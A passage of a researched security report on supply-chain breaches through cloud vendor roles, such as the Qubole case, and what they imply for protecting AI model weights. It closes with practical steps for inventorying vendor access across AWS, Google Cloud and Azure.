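The intruder copied files the same way everywhere, by listing the buckets, listing and inspecting the files inside, and downloading them. Morrow and colleagues think the intruder was opportunistic, because the intruder took whatever each role could read instead of searching for particular data. The intruder sometimes downloaded entire buckets in a single session. BleepingComputer, a security news site, cited Sentra as saying that one customer alone lost millions of files.

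The intruder also collected passwords and keys from Lambda environment variables, Secrets Manager and Parameter Store. Sentra reports that they read the start-up scripts of virtual machines too. Sentra counted about 100 passwords and keys collected in seven minutes, or one every four seconds, which suggests that the intruder used a program. The downloaded files contained thousands more credentials.

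Some of these roles had broader permissions than ReadOnlyAccess, AWS's broadest read-only policy, since that policy doesn't reveal the Secrets Manager values that were stolen. Partial restrictions didn't help much. When a customer's settings blocked one way of reading Lambda variables, the intruder used another.

They then checked which of the stolen credentials worked, using TruffleHog, an open-source program that security teams run to find leaked passwords. It tested AWS keys with a call that needs no permissions and only returns the identity of the key's owner. It also tested client secrets for Microsoft's Entra ID and for Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. A working Okta or Entra credential could lead from a company's AWS account into its email, documents or source code. Wiz reports the tests, but not whether the intruder used the credentials afterwards.

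Sentra found no write actions, meaning the intruder changed and deleted nothing. This was at least as much the intruder's choice as a limit of the roles, because Qubole needs to start machines in its customers' accounts and save results there, and a role that can do this can usually do damage too.

Wiz found one sign of other plans, a disk image that the OVH server had hosted. The image starts a computer in Linux, sends a list of its disks and network connections to the server, and runs whatever instructions the server returns. After 90 minutes it restarts the computer, which wipes the traces. The image loads software for reading Windows disks, so its author probably meant it for Windows machines. Wiz found no case of anyone using it.

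### How many victims

Morrow and colleagues mention "multiple victim AWS environments" but give no number. In the press, Arghire (2026) reported more than twelve organisations in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*, while *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments*, Capstone Technologies Group's summary of the BleepingComputer article, reported dozens.

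Both figures probably come from one article by Sentra. Near the top, Sentra wrote that "dozens of Qubole customers were impacted", and a few paragraphs later that the intruder hacked more than a dozen organisations. The two statements are compatible, and Sentra may have meant different things by "impacted" and "hacked". The safest figure is that more than a dozen organisations lost control of data in their AWS accounts. The total may be several times higher, but only Sentra has said so, and the reports that Sentra "confirmed" dozens of victims aren't a second source.

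Sentra and Wiz may not know about every victim, because they learn about intrusions mainly from their own customers and companies that ask for help. A former Qubole customer that uses neither company's product would have to find the intrusion itself, in an account it may no longer watch closely.

### What the reports leave open

The main unknown is how the intruder got Qubole's credentials, which Capstone Technologies Group notes is missing from the reporting. They could have come from an employee's laptop, leaked source code or a break-in at Qubole itself, and each would have different implications for the safety of other vendors. The intruder used IAM users, so the cause may have been a stolen long-lived access key. If so, Qubole's customers were exposed through one of Qubole's own long-lived keys, even though they had avoided handing out theirs.

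Wiz hasn't linked the campaign to any known group and doesn't know what the intruder did with the data. BleepingComputer found no public statement from Qubole, which hadn't answered its email by publication. Qubole may have written to its customers privately. Sentra says the activity stopped while the trust policies were still in place, so nothing on the customers' side had forced the intruder out.

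It is also unknown whether any victim was an AI developer. Wiz names no victims, and Sentra describes stolen customer profiles, database backups and passwords. But BleepingComputer notes that companies use Qubole for machine-learning jobs as well as data processing. An intruder who copies whole buckets also takes any trained models in them, possibly without knowing it.

### What AWS said

In a statement sent to BleepingComputer on 11 November and included in AndreyEx's translation, AWS said that the incident hadn't affected its services and that the intruders had used an outside vendor's credentials to take on roles that customers had set up for that vendor. AWS advised customers to review their cross-account roles regularly, remove integrations they no longer use, grant only the permissions a vendor needs, and add conditions to trust policies, such as limits on the IP addresses that requests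 may come from. It advised customers who suspect a break-in to follow its guidance on compromised credentials or contact its support staff.

The evidence supports AWS on the main point, since nobody has reported a flaw in AWS. AWS's advice also fits this case. Most of the roles were unused, so a regular review would have caught them. All the intruder's requests that Sentra saw came from Mullvad or OVH, while Qubole's legitimate traffic came from inside AWS. A trust policy that accepted only Qubole's usual addresses would therefore have refused those requests.

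However, a customer who had followed AWS's instructions for adding a vendor would have had no address condition. In the Example Corp walkthrough, the trust policy contains the vendor's account number and the external ID. Sentra says in the victims' defence that they had set up their Qubole roles the way AWS recommends. An intruder working from one of the vendor's machines would also pass an address condition, as would anyone who rents a machine from AWS if the customer has allowed AWS's addresses in general.

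### Anodot and stolen login tokens

Half a year earlier, in April 2026, thieves had used a different kind of vendor access to copy data belonging to Snowflake customers. Anodot sells software that watches companies' business data for unusual changes, so it needs standing access to the services where its customers keep that data, including Snowflake. The thieves used stolen login tokens, which a service issues to a program so that the program can sign in without a password.

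Much of what is public about the case comes from the thieves, who were trying to extort money. They told BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel reproduces, that the thefts stemmed from a security incident at Anodot, and they hinted that they had been inside the company for some time. They also said AI detection had blocked them when they tried to take data from Salesforce, which many companies use to keep track of their customers.

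The payments firm Payoneer said it knew of a security incident at Anodot but that its own review found it hadn't been affected. The thieves gave BleepingComputer the names of companies they claimed to have robbed, but it didn't publish them because it couldn't confirm them, and only Payoneer replied to its questions. BleepingComputer's report therefore supports a breach at Anodot, but no company in it confirmed a loss. Extortionists gain from claiming many victims, so the thieves' list is poor evidence by itself.

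### What a stolen token gives that a role does not

Vendors with stored tokens and vendors with roles both have standing access, but a thief needs different things to use them.

| | Stored login tokens | Vendor identity that can take on customers' roles |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | A copy of each customer's token | One working credential for the vendor's identity, and the ARN and external ID of each customer's role |
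| What it opens | One service, such as Snowflake, with the rights of that token | Whatever each role permits, which may include files, secrets and settings across an AWS account |
| When the vendor removes the thief | The tokens keep working until they expire or someone revokes them | The thief can't start new sessions, and sessions already open end within 12 hours |
| How to end it for every customer at once | The vendor or the service revokes all the tokens | The vendor disables one identity |

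The main advantage of tokens to a thief is that someone who copies a database of them in one night can use them for weeks without further access to the vendor. The Qubole intruder, by contrast, had to keep control of Qubole's identities, because AWS checked them each time a session began. If Qubole had disabled both users on 15 October, the intruder could not have opened any more sessions as those users at any customer.

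A role gives a thief more reach than a Snowflake token does. A single credential was enough to enter accounts at more than a dozen companies, and in each of them the intruder could search several services for more passwords. A Snowflake token doesn't give access to the start-up scripts of the customer's virtual machines. A customer also can't cut off an intruder's access through a vendor role by changing its own passwords and keys, because the credential that opens the role belongs to the vendor.

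Qubole's customers faced both kinds of theft in the same month. Le Monde Informatique reports that Wiz found a separate campaign between 8 and 11 October in which someone used AWS keys that customers had created for their Qubole integrations. The thief got into a few accounts. Wiz found no definite link between the two campaigns, although their timing suggests they may have had a common source. Customers with keys had to cancel them, and those with roles had to delete or change the role.

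### Earlier breaches

Companies had left a former vendor's access open before the Qubole case. Gainsight sells software that helps companies keep their customers, and the software connects to Salesforce through an app that each company approves. In November 2025, Salesforce announced it was investigating a breach that had exposed customers' data through Gainsight's apps.

One of the affected companies was Sentry, which sells software for finding errors in other companies' programs. Its contract with Gainsight ended on 15 August 2025, and the data Gainsight held was deleted soon afterwards. But Sentry hadn't switched off the Gainsight app in its own Salesforce account. On 23 October, 69 days after the contract ended, someone used the app to run several queries that reached internal information about the Salesforce account and a few details about employees, such as names, job titles and email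 addresses.

The number of victims was unclear in that case too. Kaseya's *The week in breach news* first says Google confirmed data theft from more than 200 companies, but then says Google's Threat Intelligence Group knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, some of which may not have lost any data.

On 20 November, Salesforce deactivated the Gainsight app itself, which cut off the access without waiting for Sentry to act. AWS's statement on Qubole doesn't mention a comparable step, which would have been to block Qubole's account from taking on roles, at the risk of breaking the product for companies that still used it.

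In another 2025 incident, attackers reached files in S3. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) summarises Google's report on it. In August, attackers published a malicious version of nx, a widely used package of programming tools. When an employee of one company opened a code editor with an nx plugin, the plugin updated itself and ran a program that stole the employee's token for GitHub, a service that stores source code and runs build jobs.

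1. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to search the company's GitHub account and found the credentials of an account used by its build jobs.
2. With those, it took on an AWS role that the company had created for its build jobs on GitHub. The role trusted tokens signed by GitHub.
3. The role was allowed to create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights.
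4. As administrator, it copied files from S3 buckets, shut down production machines and databases, and made the company's private source code public.

UNC6426 went from the stolen token to administrator rights in less than 72 hours. The role wasn't strictly a vendor role, because the company's own jobs used it and GitHub wasn't breached. But the case shows what can happen when a role that trusts an outside service can also create roles. Unlike the intruder at Qubole's customers, who only read and copied, UNC6426 copied the files and then destroyed the systems.

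### The same sequence at an AI developer

Tarn, the invented AI developer, can stand in for one of Qubole's former customers. Suppose Tarn used a data platform until the spring, and the platform's role could only list and read the files in `tarn-checkpoints`. The role requires an external ID. Tarn has since moved to another product and forgotten the role. In October an intruder gains control of the platform's AWS account and customer records.

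An intruder could enter Tarn's account the same way intruders entered those of Qubole's customers, by sending AWS the ARN of Tarn's role with the correct ID and receiving credentials. Tarn could have prevented this by deleting the role in the spring. Accepting requests only from the platform's own IP addresses would also have worked, if the intruder used a rented server elsewhere. If Tarn were still a customer, it would need the role, so only the address restriction would be an option.

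The Qubole intruder began by listing the buckets. Tarn's role doesn't have that permission, so AWS would deny the request. This would slow an intruder down but probably not stop them, because the platform needs a bucket's name to read it, and the name is likely stored in the same records as the ARN.

**Collecting passwords.** The narrow role can't read Secrets Manager, Parameter Store or any program's settings, so the intruder would find nothing to test with TruffleHog except credentials that someone had left in the checkpoint files. With a broader role, the intruder might find a key like the one for `publisher`, which gives access to the finished models in `tarn-releases`. Tarn would then have to cancel that key as well as close the role. Even with a broad role, Tarn can prevent this step by keeping no long-lived credentials where a vendor can read them.

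**Copying the files.** The narrow role doesn't prevent copying, because its only permission is to read the checkpoints. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 19 minutes to copy, well within a default session. A model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours, but the intruder could renew the session as needed, and Sentra saw downloads that ran for days.

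Tarn could have stopped the copying by keeping the checkpoints out of the bucket that the platform reads. It could also have encrypted them with a customer-managed key that the platform wasn't allowed to use, but only if the platform doesn't need the checkpoints for its work. If it does, a bucket rule that refuses requests from unexpected networks could still stop a download to an OVH server. The usual advice, to limit how much the role can read, doesn't help if the role is supposed to read the weights.

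The Qubole intruder sometimes took whole buckets without sorting them. This kind of theft could include model weights even though an opportunistic thief might not want them, since passwords and customer records are easier to sell and very large files are slow to copy. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that in a separate breach that October, intruders also reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

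Victims of the Qubole breach could make their stolen passwords and keys useless by changing them. Tarn could delete the role and cancel every credential in the account, but the intruder would still have a working copy of the model.

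## What is publicly known about AI developers' own vendors

Tarn is invented, and real AI developers don't publish the roles in their cloud accounts. Some of their vendors are still publicly known, because privacy rules lead companies that handle personal data for business customers to disclose which outside firms, usually called sub-processors, also process it.

### What the published lists show

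OpenAI's list, updated on 9 July 2026, has 19 outside companies. Six of them provide cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, Google, AWS, Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras. The others include Snowflake for data warehousing, Fivetran for copying data between systems, Okta for checking users' logins, and Intercom and Salesforce for customer support.

OpenAI's list of companies that process customer data includes no observability, cost-management or security-scanning vendors, but OpenAI may still use some. A cost-management product that reads bills and machine settings may never process customer data, so OpenAI would have no reason to list it, however much its cloud role allowed it to read.

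StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's list as of 10 June 2026, which includes Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure for all products, Stripe for billing and WorkOS for single sign-on. A July 2024 version of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* also included Retool, for user support, safety and monitoring, and Sentry, for error handling. Sentry later lost some of its own data through an old Gainsight app, which shows how a developer could also be exposed through its vendors' vendors.

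Most products on these lists don't need a role in the developer's cloud account. The table shows how such products usually work, which may differ from how these two developers have set them up.

| Kind of vendor | Example | How it usually gets data | Does it usually need a vendor role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data warehouse | Snowflake (OpenAI) | Loads files from the customer's bucket, or receives them from another program | Often, for particular buckets |
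| Data copying | Fivetran (OpenAI) | Connects to the customer's databases and buckets | Sometimes |
| Error tracking | Sentry (Anthropic, 2024) | The customer's programs send it error reports | No |
| Customer support | Intercom (both) | Users write to it directly | No |
| Billing | Stripe (Anthropic) | The customer's software sends it payment details | No |

A vendor's place on a developer's vendor list, or a developer's name on the vendor's website, shows only that the two companies do business. OpenAI, for example, could let Snowflake load files through a role that can read only one bucket, in an account that holds no model weights, or OpenAI could send the data to Snowflake and create no role. To find out whether Snowflake could read model weights, an outsider would need to know the role's trust and permissions policies, where the weights are stored and the rules on their encryption key,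 none of which the list includes.

### How far the general evidence applies

The AWS rules described earlier apply to every AWS customer, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unknown whether either company has given a vendor a role that can read its weights. The rates that Wiz and Datadog found among their own customers don't show how likely this is.

Large developers use more clouds than the average customer. To answer users' requests on a cloud provider's machines, a developer normally has to load a model's weights there. OpenAI has six infrastructure providers, so it probably keeps copies of its weights on several clouds, each with its own permissions system. A vendor role on AWS can't reach a copy on Oracle's cloud, which limits the damage from any one role. But a security team has to check each cloud separately, and a mistake on any of them could expose the weights.

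A later RAND report, on protecting the ideas behind AI models, suggests that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in RAND's lower security levels, since these are close to ordinary good practice. This is a guess, not based on inspections. The report also notes that the ideas behind models are spread across code, documents and messages. A vendor that can't access the weights may still be able to read valuable research in a developer's source code or logs.

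### The Mixpanel incident

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives details of a breach at one of the company's vendors. Mixpanel sells web analytics, which track how people use a website. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, where software developers manage their use of OpenAI's models.

According to OpenAI, Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) dates the discovery to 8 November and reports that the attacker got in with a phishing text message. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating and shared the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

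The data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. OpenAI says the attacker didn't get chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. In December it clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the platform site.

Mixpanel received data from OpenAI's website, but nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that it held a role in OpenAI's cloud account. Web analytics normally work through code in the web page that reports each visit to the vendor, so the vendor doesn't need access to the customer's cloud account. OpenAI says the attacker had no unauthorised access to its infrastructure. The breach therefore didn't open a route to model weights, and it would be wrong to cite it as a near miss.

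The Mixpanel incident shows how much a developer depends on a vendor that holds its data. OpenAI received the dataset 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the attack. If the attacker had used a vendor role instead, OpenAI could have looked for the activity in its own logs. OpenAI couldn't recover what the attacker had taken, but it stopped sending more data by removing Mixpanel from its services, and it ended its use of the company. It also began wider security reviews of its vendors and said it was raising its requirements for all of them, but its notice doesn't include the new requirements.

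### What RAND recommended

The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights of the most advanced AI models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. One is "Vendors with access to information". Its examples include security tools that can read a company's code and specialists who automatically manage its cloud spending. Vendors of both kinds commonly ask for roles.

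RAND warns that a breach of such a vendor can expose a developer's data even if the vendor's network is completely separate. Its two real examples are the breach of the US government's personnel office, in which attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly involved attacks on five vendors. Neither involved a cloud role, and the Qubole breach is much closer to the arrangement developers have with monitoring and cost vendors.

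RAND sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the parts most relevant to vendors.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Review the security of every new vendor, remove permissions that nobody needs, and control or search for copies of the weights |
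| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Give no outside service access to the weights, and give nobody persistent access |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Have a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected systems that hold them |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Build all software in-house or get it from an extremely reliable source |

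A vendor role that can read weights breaks both level 3 rules in the table, because the vendor is an outside service with standing access. RAND gives periodic renewal of permissions as an example of how to avoid persistent access, but the hourly renewal of AWS credentials wouldn't count, because the customer doesn't approve it. The rule covers the weights and the code that protects them, so a cost vendor that can read only the bill could keep its standing role.

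The level 3 rule can't be meant to exclude cloud providers, because RAND allows weights to stay in the cloud at that level, on a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet level 4.

Tarn would fail earlier, at level 2. Nobody was tracking the copy of its new model in `tarn-eval`, and its monitoring vendor had permission to read files that the product didn't need.

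At level 3, even the developer's own staff lose direct read access and have to use interfaces that make copying difficult. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but the machine sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 40 years. Copying a compressed version with half a byte per weight, which RAND says can still perform well, would take about 10. A vendor role that reads files straight from a bucket bypasses this protection.

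Some developers would have to change how they work to follow these rules. A developer that uses a managed-training company for its most valuable models can't meet level 3. RAND acknowledges that many existing practices, including the use of popular software for studying models' internals, don't satisfy its limits on access.

RAND offers the levels as guidance, and no one certifies developers against them. Its experts disagreed more about supply-chain attacks than about ordinary hacking. The case for keeping vendors away from weights doesn't depend on which experts are right, since an intruder took data from Qubole's customers using only the vendor's credentials and the IDs. How much a developer should spend to prevent such a theft is harder to judge, because that depends on who is likely to attempt it.

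### What later proposals add

Much of the later work focuses on level 5, the top security level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* repeats the attack routes listed in the RAND study he led, including vendors with access to information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, among them decision-makers at AI companies, who are working on a level 5 standard that covers supply-chain security. The decision-makers' involvement doesn't commit their companies to adopting the standard.

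In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for stopping the most capable states. They argue that AI data centres need security standards that are specific to their use, easy to update and designed to keep people productive. Productivity matters for vendor access because developers often accept broad roles to save their engineers time. But SL5 is a distant goal for a company that hasn't yet deleted its old vendor roles, and level 2 already covers deleting them.

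*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence research institute RUSI, deals with outsiders who need access to a model itself, such as safety testers. It recommends, among other measures, access that ends after a set time. Developers could apply the same rule to software vendors.

### What developers have promised

In October 2023, OpenAI said that it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and Microsoft. It said other parties used its most capable models through an API, which lets them send requests without receiving the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the statement.

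The promise is now three years old and probably no longer describes where OpenAI's weights are, since the company's list of sub-processors includes five infrastructure providers besides Microsoft. Renting machines from a provider may not count as distributing weights to it, but in that case the promise also allows vendors to have read access. A company that lets a monitoring vendor read a bucket hasn't distributed anything, yet the vendor can copy whatever is inside.

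AI companies' safety frameworks set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In 2024, RAND found that the frameworks published by then, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's first versions, had no concrete plans for security measures. Companies have since revised their frameworks, so this criticism may be out of date. A useful commitment on vendor access would cover any outside service able to read the weights, even if it never does, and require regular checks of its permissions. Outsiders can't tell from a general promise to protect weights whether a company has reviewed its vendor roles.

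Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways to make such promises easier to check. They studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and proposed four approaches for AI:

- The government sets and enforces security standards for developers of high-risk models.
- Developers must meet security requirements before they can sell to the federal government.
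- The industry runs its own certification scheme.
- Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with the government in particular areas.

Mitch and colleagues expect the most security from the first approach, enforced standards, which would also cost companies the most. Inspectors would audit developers, and the government would run its own break-in tests. They expect the least security from the last approach, under which they think standards would be uneven across the industry. An auditor with access to a developer's accounts could list every vendor role and see what each one reads, which no outsider can do from a list of sub-processors.

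### Whether anyone has stolen weights through a vendor role

The published reports on the Qubole, Anodot, Gainsight and Mixpanel breaches don't describe a theft of model weights from an AI developer. The closest reported case is the breach at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached some customers' incomplete weights. Fireworks presumably had these weights because the customers had given them to it, not because it held roles in their cloud accounts.

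Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral had given its model to early customers, so whoever leaked them didn't need to break into a cloud account. The public learned of both leaks because the files appeared on the internet.

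A thief who published stolen weights or demanded money for them would probably attract similar attention, so the lack of reports is some evidence that this hasn't happened often. It is much weaker evidence about thieves who keep the model for private use, because the developer may never find out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and AWS doesn't record reads of stored files unless the customer turns that on.

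A developer that discovered an intrusion might not announce it. Breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data, and model weights usually don't count as personal data. OpenAI had users to notify after the Mixpanel breach, but a company that lost only weights might not have to tell anyone. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A developer could therefore still be unaware of an intruder who entered its account through a vendor role in 2025.

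## Building an inventory of vendor access

Customers control the settings that let vendors into their cloud accounts, so an AI developer can list its vendors' access without asking the vendors. Datadog recommends keeping an inventory of this access. Most companies' inventories would be short, since Datadog found a median of three vendor roles, but a large AI developer has more accounts, uses more clouds, and has vendors that get access without a role.

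The inventory should record whether a role requires an external ID but leave out the ID itself, because it would help someone who had stolen the vendor's AWS credentials. The developer can do most of the work with the cloud providers' own tools, whereas a security vendor hired to do it would need its own access to the accounts.

### Step 1: List the accounts

Listing the company's cloud accounts shows where to look for vendor access and which account numbers are the company's own. AWS Organizations, which groups a company's accounts, can list them, and Google Cloud and Azure can similarly list projects and subscriptions. Expense claims and card statements may reveal accounts outside the organisation, such as one that a researcher opened on a credit card or one that came with an acquired company. These accounts are also not subject to the organisation-wide limits.

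AWS divides its data centres into Regions. A role works in all of them, but each bucket, key and snapshot belongs to one, so the inventory should include every Region where the company stores anything.

### Step 2: List the roles that outsiders can use

One AWS operation, `GetAccountAuthorizationDetails`, returns every role in an account with its trust policy, its permissions and its last use. The inventory needs each role whose trust policy names one of these:

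- an account number that isn't on the list from step 1
- a star, which admits callers from any account if they meet the policy's conditions
- an outside sign-in service, such as the ones that Microsoft Defender for Cloud and GitHub build jobs use

Many roles of the last kind can stay off the list because they are for the company's own staff, who log in to AWS through a service such as Okta.

For each remaining role, the inventory should record its account, the identity it trusts, and whether it requires an external ID. An external ID condition that accepts any value, for example through a wildcard, counts as missing.

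### Step 3: List what the company shares without a role

This step starts with buckets whose resource policies give a vendor access. A bucket can also give outsiders access through an access control list, an older kind of permission, or through an access point, an extra address for the bucket with its own policy.

Encryption keys need the same search. Besides its policy, a key can have grants, which are separate permissions to use the key. Tenable found a vendor whose setup template asked for both `kms:Decrypt` and `kms:CreateGrant` on every key in the account. A vendor with `kms:CreateGrant` can let another identity use a key without changing the key's policy, so someone who reads only the policies won't notice.

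Instead of a policy, each disk snapshot has a list of accounts that may use it, and the owner can make an unencrypted snapshot public, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*.

An AI developer should also check its container images, the shared file systems of its training clusters, and its machine images (templates for starting a virtual machine with files already on its disk), since any of these may contain model weights. This search can turn up forgotten copies of a model as well as forgotten vendors.

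### Step 4: List the keys that vendors hold

Vendors may also hold access keys, which are more dangerous to forget than roles because they work from anywhere. AWS can produce a credential report, a table of every user in an account with the age and last use of each key. *Key learnings from the 2024 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2024) recommends it for finding unused credentials. The report will probably show some, since Datadog found that 60% of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and that more than half of those users had credentials unused for over 90 days.

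The report gives the user's name but not who holds the key. If the name doesn't identify the holder, CloudTrail may still show which employee created the key. It also records the IP addresses that requests come from, which the developer can compare with the addresses vendors publish.

### Step 5: Repeat the search on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, a vendor may have a direct grant or a key, and each needs its own search. Grants can be made on the whole organisation, a folder of projects, one project or one bucket, and a grant at one level also applies to everything beneath it. A service account created by a customer normally has its project's name in its address, as in the invented `scanner@vendor-prod.iam.gserviceaccount.com`. If that project isn't on the list from step 1, the service account belongs to an outsider.

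For keys, Tafani-Dereeper suggests Google's Policy Analyzer, which shows when each service account in a project last authenticated. It won't show a vendor that signs in with a service account in the vendor's own project. He adds that from January 2024 Google restricted Policy Analyzer and related tools to organisations using Security Command Center, its security product.

Azure needs three lists:

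- **Outside applications.** These are the service principals in the company's tenant whose applications another tenant registered, with the roles each one has. Microsoft's own services appear here too and make the list long.
- **The company's own applications that have secrets.** A vendor may hold one of the secrets. Tafani-Dereeper gives a query that lists the applications with their credentials, but it doesn't cover the outside applications, because their secrets are in the vendors' tenants.
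- **Delegations through Azure Lighthouse.** The vendor's staff sign in to their own tenant, so they don't appear among the company's users.

Datadog found credentials more than a year old on 62% of Google Cloud service accounts and 46% of Microsoft Entra ID applications.

### Step 6: List the tokens inside data platforms

A cloud provider's settings don't show login tokens like those stolen in the Anodot case. An administrator of each data platform therefore has to list its outside logins, tokens and connected apps, with what each can read and when it expires. The services where a developer keeps code or models, such as GitHub, Hugging Face and its experiment tracker, need the same kind of list.

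One vendor can gain access through another. Snowflake can read files in a customer's bucket through a role the customer created for it. If the customer lets a business-monitoring vendor log in to Snowflake and use that connection, the monitoring vendor can read the same files. AWS's logs would show only Snowflake's role, so the inventory should list the monitoring vendor separately and note that it can read the bucket.

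### What the AWS tools find and miss

IAM Access Analyzer automates much of steps 2 and 3. The customer sets a zone of trust, either one account or the whole organisation, and the tool reports resources that allow access from outside it. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool translates each policy into logical statements and uses solvers to work out what access they allow. Access Analyzer doesn't look at access logs, so it reports even vendor roles that nobody has ever used. Findings can take up to 30 minutes to update after a policy changes.

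These findings are free, but AWS charges for the tool's reports on unused access based on the number of roles and users, according to AWS's *Findings for external and unused access*.

| Tool | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access Analyzer, external access | Roles, buckets, keys, snapshots and several other resources that admit outsiders | What a vendor role may read, machine images, and buckets, keys and snapshots in Regions where the customer hasn't turned it on |
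| Access Analyzer, internal access | Users and roles inside the organisation that can reach the buckets the customer selects | Buckets the customer didn't select, disk snapshots and container images |
| Access Analyzer, unused access | Roles, keys and permissions that nobody has used for a chosen number of days | Vendors that use their own identities instead of the customer's roles or users |
| Last-used date | When and in which Region someone last used a role | Who used it, and any use more than 400 days ago |
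| Prowler's check of vendor roles | Roles that trust outsiders and have AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy | Roles with equally broad policies under another name |
| Prowler's check of buckets | Bucket policies that name outside accounts | Vendor roles in the same account as the bucket |

For roles, the external findings depend only on the trust policy, so a cost vendor that can read just the bill looks the same as a monitoring vendor with ReadOnlyAccess.

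If an encryption key's policy allows access to only one administrator role, Access Analyzer can't read the policy and reports an error instead of a result, which can be misread. Keys that protect model weights are the most likely to have such a strict policy. AWS provides a policy statement that lets the tool read a key's policy and grants without letting it decrypt anything.

If Tarn chose its whole organisation as the zone of trust, Access Analyzer would report nothing about `tarn-checkpoints`, because that bucket's policy trusts only Tarn's own research account. The monitoring vendor could still read the files through its role in that account. AWS says an internal-access analyzer combines the policies on identities and resources with organisation-wide limits, so it could find this route. Tarn would first have to select the bucket for monitoring, then recognise the vendor's role among those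 of its own staff. The internal analyzer doesn't monitor encryption keys, so Tarn would still have to check what the key allows.

Access Analyzer is also a poor place to keep the inventory. Customers can archive a finding after approving a vendor, and an unchanged policy produces no new finding. If Tarn archived the finding for its data platform's role in 2024, that finding would have stayed archived after the contract ended.

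Prowler, an open-source program that checks cloud accounts against a list of rules, has a rule called *IAM role does not grant ReadOnlyAccess to external AWS accounts*. The rule looks only for the ReadOnlyAccess policy, so a role with a hand-written policy that allows `s3:Get*` on every bucket would pass. So would a data platform's role that reads every checkpoint in a single bucket.

The name of Prowler's check *Ensure IAM Service Roles prevents against a cross-service confused deputy attack* could also mislead a customer. The check covers roles that AWS's own services use, so passing it doesn't show that vendor roles require external IDs. AWS's sample rule for vendors checks that the trust policy specifies an external ID.

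The suggested fix in Prowler's *S3 bucket policy does not allow cross-account access* check is risky for model weights because its command deletes the entire bucket policy, including any explicit deny that keeps a vendor role out.

Two settings in Prowler's *Configuration File* can also hide problems. One lets customers list trusted account numbers, so that sharing a bucket with those accounts no longer fails the check. The other limits how many snapshots Prowler examines, starting with the newest, so it could miss an old snapshot that someone made public years ago. Both are off by default.

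Prowler also helps find indirect access because it searches start-up scripts, function settings and container settings for credentials. It should find Tarn's key for `publisher`. An optional test logs in with each credential to see whether it works. This creates log records like those the Qubole intruder left by using TruffleHog, so the security team should know about it in advance.

Commercial products also miss some vendor access. Datadog's security rule *IAM role has trust policy containing external principal* doesn't treat Datadog's integration accounts as external, so a customer that builds its inventory from this rule has to add Datadog's own role by hand.

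### Step 7: Put a company's name to each account number

A trust policy contains a twelve-digit account number, and AWS doesn't tell customers who owns the account. The best evidence of ownership is the vendor's setup documentation, which often lists the account number that customers should trust.

Volunteers also maintain lists of account numbers. *Known AWS Accounts* gives each vendor's name, other brand names, account numbers and links to the public pages that mention them. Its maintainers want numbers to be publicly documented, partly to make sure they belong to the named company. *Publicly-Listed AWS Accounts* is a similar list that records an owner, purpose and source for each number. Outsiders can propose entries for both, so the linked sources are worth checking. Some vendors don't publish their numbers, so a number missing from both lists may still belong to a vendor.

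Breach reports sometimes provide more vendor account numbers. Morrow and colleagues identified 805246085872 as an account that Qubole's platform uses to access its customers' accounts. Any company that has ever tried Qubole can search its trust policies for that number.

Purchasing records rarely contain account numbers, but they show which vendors the company was dealing with when someone created the role. The role's name is weaker evidence, because anyone who can create a role can name it after a well-known vendor. If the name suggests one company and the account number belongs to another, the security team should investigate.

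Some numbers will match nothing. A developer can deal with them in this order:

1. Check whether the number belonged to the company itself, to a firm it bought, or to a contractor.
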